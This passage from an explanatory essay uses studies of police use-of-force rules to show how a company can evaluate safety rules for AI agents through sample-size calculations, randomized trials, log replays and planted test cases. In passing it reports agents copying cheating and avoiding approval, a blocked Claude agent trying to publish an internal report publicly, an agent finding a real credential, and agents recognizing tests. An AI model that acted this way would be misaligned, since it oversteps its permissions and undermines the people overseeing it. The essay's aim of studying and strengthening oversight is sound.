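The payments company could make similar mistakes when it compares its teams. A team that logs every blocked command will appear to have more dangerous agents than a team that logs only completed actions. Before comparing them, the company has to make both teams count the same events the same way.

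### A suspicious correlation

Thomas, Reeves and colleagues (2021), in *US law enforcement policy predictors of race-specific police fatalities during 2015–16*, found that police agencies with a mission statement had 30% fewer killings per resident than agencies without one, with a confidence interval of 16% to 42% fewer. A mission statement is a short text about an agency's values and goals, and should hardly affect the number of killings.

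Only 15 of the 449 agencies lacked a mission statement, so a few unusual agencies could account for the whole result. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 388 agencies, but a large total doesn't help much when one group has only 15. Their method can also produce too narrow a confidence interval when one group is this small. The comparison in the Florida study was even more lopsided, since 63 of its 65 agencies had clear internal procedures for reporting force.

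The sample included only agencies whose officers had killed someone in 2015 or 2016, which can distort the rates. Suppose the police in ten towns of 50,000 people have no mission statement, and they kill one person in each of two towns. The true rate is 0.4 per 100,000 residents. Leaving out the eight towns without a killing would raise it to 2 per 100,000, five times the true rate. Big cities nearly always have at least one killing, so their rates would hardly change. If agencies without mission statements tend to be small, they would look more dangerous than they are. This probably doesn't fully explain the study's results, because Thomas and colleagues adjusted for agency size and got similar results when they left out places with fewer than 35,000 people.

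Thomas and colleagues also tested 13 policies against four measures: killings of all civilians, and of White, Black and non-White civilians separately. They found seven significant results in these 52 comparisons, where chance alone would produce two or three on average. In the same analysis, extra training for new recruits was associated with 27% more killings. That result was just short of significance, but few people would cut training because of it. A mission statement is more likely to be a sign of a well-organized agency than a cause of fewer deaths. The researchers call their study exploratory and say that it can't establish causes.

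Suppose the payments company finds that teams with a written purpose for each agent have fewer breaches. Before requiring this of every team, it should count the teams without written purposes and check whether they do the same kind of work as the others.

### New rules and the national injury rate

Another approach is to ask whether harm fell as the rules spread. Sutton and Dahir had policies from both periods for 89 of the 100 largest US cities. They could compare the spread of two rules, which the table sets beside the national rate of injuries caused by police:

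| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Departments that ban chokeholds | 22% (2015–16) | 92% (2023) |
| Departments that require officers to stop a colleague's excessive force | 29% (2015–16) | 93% (2023) |
| National injury rate, as a share of the 2004 rate | 100% (2004) | 92% (2021) |

(The summary of their report gives 95% for the second rule, but 93% matches their count of departments that changed.) Many of the chokehold bans still allow the hold when an officer may use deadly force.

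*Racial and Ethnic Inequalities for Nonfatal Legal Intervention Injuries* (Kim, Solomon and Feldman, JAMA Network Open, 2025) estimates, from a national sample of hospital emergency departments, that police and other legal authorities, including private security guards, caused 1.5 million injuries that needed emergency care between 2004 and 2021. The 2021 rate could have been anywhere from 71% to 119% of the 2004 rate. In a separate essay, Kim and colleagues conclude that policy changes meant to reduce police violence do not appear to have succeeded.

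The data do not support a conclusion that strong, partly because many of the rules were too new. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Chokeholds and Other Neck Restraints* (2021), 73 of the 100 largest agencies had banned or severely restricted neck restraints by January 2021, and 46 of them had done so only since June 2020. Chovatia (2025) notes that 30 states passed laws on police force in 2020 and 2021. The injury data end in 2021, so they cover little of the time officers worked under these rules.

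The 100 largest cities also have only about 64 million residents, roughly a fifth of the US population. If new rules had cut injuries there by 20% and changed nothing elsewhere, the national rate would have fallen by about 4%, far too little for this study to detect. Most of the injuries came from blows or falls, and only 1.3% from gunshots, so a rule that prevented many shootings would barely change the total.

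Even basic counts of injuries from police force are uncertain. *Injuries Due to Law Enforcement Use of Force in the United States* (Strömmer, Leith and colleagues, 2023) compared two national hospital datasets for 2006 to 2015. One contained 529,259 such injuries and the other 870,779. Local rates can also change while the national rate stays flat. *Association of Legal Intervention Injuries With Race and Ethnicity* (Mooney, McConville and colleagues, 2018) found that injuries per resident in California rose until 2009 and then declined through 2015.

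Deaths are easier to count than injuries, but changes in the number of deaths are just as hard to explain. Campaign Zero's *Mapping Police Violence* recorded 1,314 people killed by US police in 2025, 5% fewer than in 2024 and the first fall in six years. Experts interviewed by News From The States suggested stricter rules as one cause, along with better training, fewer officers on patrol and less crime.

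### What neck-restraint bans can and can't explain

The largest study of a single rule, *Neck-restraint bans, law enforcement officer unions, and police killings*, gives a more hopeful result. Beck, Antonelli and LaScala-Gruenewald (2024) used data on 2,183 US cities from 2009 to 2021 and found fewer killings by police in cities that banned neck restraints, as well as less crime and fewer assaults on officers. They conclude that a ban is probably an effective way to reduce deaths.

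But the ban can directly prevent only a few deaths. Beck says in Rutgers' *Neck Restraint Bans Linked to Reduction in Police-Involved Fatalities, Lower Crime Rates* that asphyxiation accounts for just 1% to 2% of deaths caused by police. If killings in a city fell by 10%, most of the people saved would otherwise have died in another way, most likely from gunshots.

Most of any larger drop must therefore have a cause other than the physical effect of the ban. Beck and colleagues suggest that bans may discourage lethal force in general, or may work as part of a wider set of rules. All the cities with bans also had other limits on force, and Beck says the study can't show whether a ban would work alone. The lower crime rate is another reason for caution. A ban on neck restraints has no obvious way to prevent burglaries, so the cities that adopted bans may have had better-run departments.

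One way to separate these explanations is to compare asphyxiation deaths, which the ban should affect most, with shootings. If bans work directly, asphyxiation deaths should fall more sharply, but Beck and colleagues report that this link "remains unclear". Asphyxiation deaths are so rare that even a sample of 2,183 cities may be too small to show a difference. Officers may also not have followed the bans. An NPR review, reported by KPBS (2020), found that bans in some of the largest departments were largely ineffective and laxly enforced. Departments that banned chokeholds often still allowed a different kind of neck hold.

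The rarity of deaths also makes it hard to show that a hold is safe. Shelfer cites a study of three agencies in which none of 944 neck restraints by trained officers caused a death or serious injury. By the rule of thumb used earlier for deletions, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 315.

A company can use the same reasoning to check its own results. Suppose mistaken deletions fall by 40% after it introduces a rule on deletions. If mistaken payments, which the rule doesn't cover, also fall by 40%, the cause is probably something other than the rule, such as a better model.

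### How many incidents a comparison needs

Counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. A city that averages 10 police shootings a year could easily have 13 one year and 7 the next without any change in its rules. Before starting a comparison, a company should therefore calculate how many incidents it needs to tell a real difference from chance.

Suppose a rule really does cut incidents by 30%, and the company compares equal periods before and after introducing it. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The calculation has four steps:

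1. If N incidents are likely before the rule, 0.7N are likely afterward.
2. The square root of a random count has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) of about 0.5, however large the count. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71.
3. The expected difference has to be 2.8 times as large as that, or 1.98. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.
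4. The expected difference is √N − √(0.7N), or about 0.163√N. Setting this equal to 1.98 gives an N of about 147.

The number needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. This table shows how long the period before the rule must last, and the period afterward must be equally long:

| What the organization counts | Rate | To detect a 50% fall (46 incidents) | A 30% fall (147) | A 10% fall (1,490) |
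|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police shootings in one city | 10 a year | 5 years | 15 years | 149 years |
| Bad actions that get past the payments company's checks | 11 a year | 4 years | 13 years | 135 years |
| Bad actions its agents attempt | 2 a week | 23 weeks | 73 weeks | 14 years |
| Near misses at a larger company | 20 a week | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 75 weeks |

Most single-city police studies are too small by this standard. After Dallas required officers to report pointing their guns, shootings fell by 15%. A simple comparison would need about 640 shootings from before the rule to detect a fall of that size reliably, which would take 42 years at the city's earlier rate. Detecting a 5% fall, like the one in 2025, would require about 6,100 shootings, which is more than the number of police killings nationwide in four years.

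Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If a city had 40 shootings before a rule took effect, only a fall to 24 or fewer would be statistically significant. Even if the rule's true effect is a 15% reduction, any study of that size that finds a significant reduction will estimate it at 40% or more.

The calculation assumes that incidents occur independently, which is often untrue of agents. If 50 copies of an agent share a faulty instruction, one mistake can produce 50 bad deletions in an hour. The company should count those deletions as a single incident, or it will treat one mistake as strong evidence. If it can't group related incidents, and the variance of their counts is three times what chance would predict, it needs three times as many incidents, or about 440.

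Counting near misses is the fastest way to tell whether a policy reduces harm, but it works only if near misses reliably indicate harm. A new permission layer can block actions that would have caused harm, so near misses may rise because the layer is working. Counting all the bad actions that agents attempt, blocked or not, is less misleading, but even this count will rise if a new rule makes staff look harder for problems.

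### Assigning rules at random

A company can also decide at random which of its agents' actions fall under a new rule. Police have tested training this way. Shelfer cites a trial in which officers trained to calm situations used force 26% less often and injured 28% fewer citizens than the comparison group. A police chief would find it much harder to defend a trial that randomly allowed half the officers to shoot in more situations than the rest.

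Suppose the payments company wants to test whether its agent should need approval for payments above $5,000 instead of $10,000. It could randomly assign each supplier to one of the two limits, so that all payments to a supplier follow the same rule. The ban on paying accounts that have not passed the fraud check would still apply to all suppliers.

Such a trial takes no longer than a before-and-after study. If agents attempt two bad payments a week, one in each half, the half with the looser limit will need 147 weeks to reach 147 attempts. A before-and-after study would need about 73 weeks in each period, for the same total. But the two halves of the trial run at once, so a change in the model or a wave of fraud would affect them equally.

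A randomized trial can still give misleading results if the two groups influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating they saw in a shared record. If agents under the $5,000 limit read notes about how others avoided approval, the stricter rule will look less effective than it is. Keeping separate task histories for the two groups would reduce this risk.

The trial could also overstate the benefit, because the finance manager sees extra requests from only half of the suppliers. When the stricter limit applies to all of them, the manager may have too many requests to read each one carefully. The company could test this by giving the manager a full load of requests for a few weeks.

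People may also avoid their assigned rule, for example by asking a colleague to make a payment by hand. The company should still count that payment under the supplier's original limit. Otherwise the strict half would lose its most troublesome cases and look safer than it is.

### Replaying past actions

A company can use its permission layer's log to test a proposed rule on past actions. In a year, the payments company's agents take about 5,200 high-impact actions, about 104 of them bad. Suppose the rule would have held 70 of the bad actions and 300 of the good ones for approval. The manager would have had about seven extra requests to review each week. Nearly one in five would have been bad, so reviewing them would have been a good use of the manager's time. The company could learn this in an afternoon without exposing any customer to risk.

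A replay can make a rule look better than it is for several reasons:

- **The rule may fit old cases too closely.** If staff designed it after studying last year's mistakes, it will naturally catch them. They should write it using nine months of records and test it on the other three.
- **The records may contain later knowledge.** Someone may have marked an account as fraudulent a week after the payment. The replay must use only facts that the layer had at the time.
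- **Nobody may have noticed some of the bad actions.** They will count as good ones in the replay. A careful review of a few hundred supposedly good actions would give an idea of how many there are.
- **The agent might have done something else.** A log shows what happened when the action went ahead, not what the agent would have tried after a refusal.

The last problem is the hardest to fix, because a blocked agent may find a more dangerous route, as the Claude agent did when it tried to publish an internal report on a public website. The company can learn more by restoring a saved task in a test system and letting the agent continue under the new rule. Since an agent may act differently each time, the company should repeat each task perhaps 20 times. It can't rerun people's responses this way, so the test won't show how a supplier would have reacted to a delay or what the manager would have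 decided.

### Planting test cases

A company can test its safeguards without waiting for real mistakes by planting dangerous requests that can't actually run, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Suppose approvers now catch half of these requests, and the company hopes a clearer approval screen will raise this to 70%. It would need about 90 planted requests with each version of the screen to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company can run thousands of test cases through an automated check at once, because software, unlike a human approver, doesn't get tired or suspicious.

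Human approvers are harder to test. Sending 180 planted requests at five a week would take 36 weeks. If the finance manager normally reviews 24 requests a week, adding five would mean that about one in six is planted. A manager who expects to be tested every day may read more carefully than usual, which would make the approval process look better than it is. Spreading the tests among several approvers would help. The company should tell them that tests occur, but not when.

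An organization can also test agents with temptations, such as a fake credential in an unrelated file, like the one where the PocketOS agent found a real credential. The fake would give no access but would send an alert when an agent tried to use it. An agent that doesn't use it isn't necessarily safe, because it may have recognized the test or never opened the file.

Planted cases test only for the dangers that someone thought of. If every fake invoice has an obvious spelling mistake, a high score is weak evidence that the policy would stop a careful criminal. Reviewers can make the tests more realistic by basing them on recent near misses and having people outside the payments team write some of them.

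A high catch rate also doesn't show that total harm has fallen. If approvers catch 70% of bad payments instead of 50%, but agents attempt four a week instead of two, the number that get through rises from 1 to 1.2 a week. So the company has to combine the catch rate from planted tests with a count of real attempts.

### Deciding what to do with an unclear result

Before it looks at any data, the company should write down what it will measure, how long the study will last and what result would change the rule. If it tests ten outcomes and reports only the best, it may repeat the mission statement problem. Checking the results too often causes a similar error. A team that tests for a significant difference ten times during a trial, and stops as soon as it finds one, has about a 19% chance of a false positive, compared with 5% for a single test.

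Many studies will still end without a clear answer, even when they are done honestly. Suppose the payments company has to stop its trial early, with 60 bad payments attempted under the $10,000 limit and 50 under the $5,000 limit. The stricter limit had 17% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% fewer to 21% more, so the company shouldn't announce that the stricter limit works or that it has failed.

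The decision then depends on how much work and delay the limit adds. If it adds ten minutes of approvals a week, the company can reasonably keep it and continue counting. If it takes up a full day and delays payments to honest suppliers, the company could return to the $10,000 limit and use planted invoices to test whether approvers catch bad payments between the two limits.
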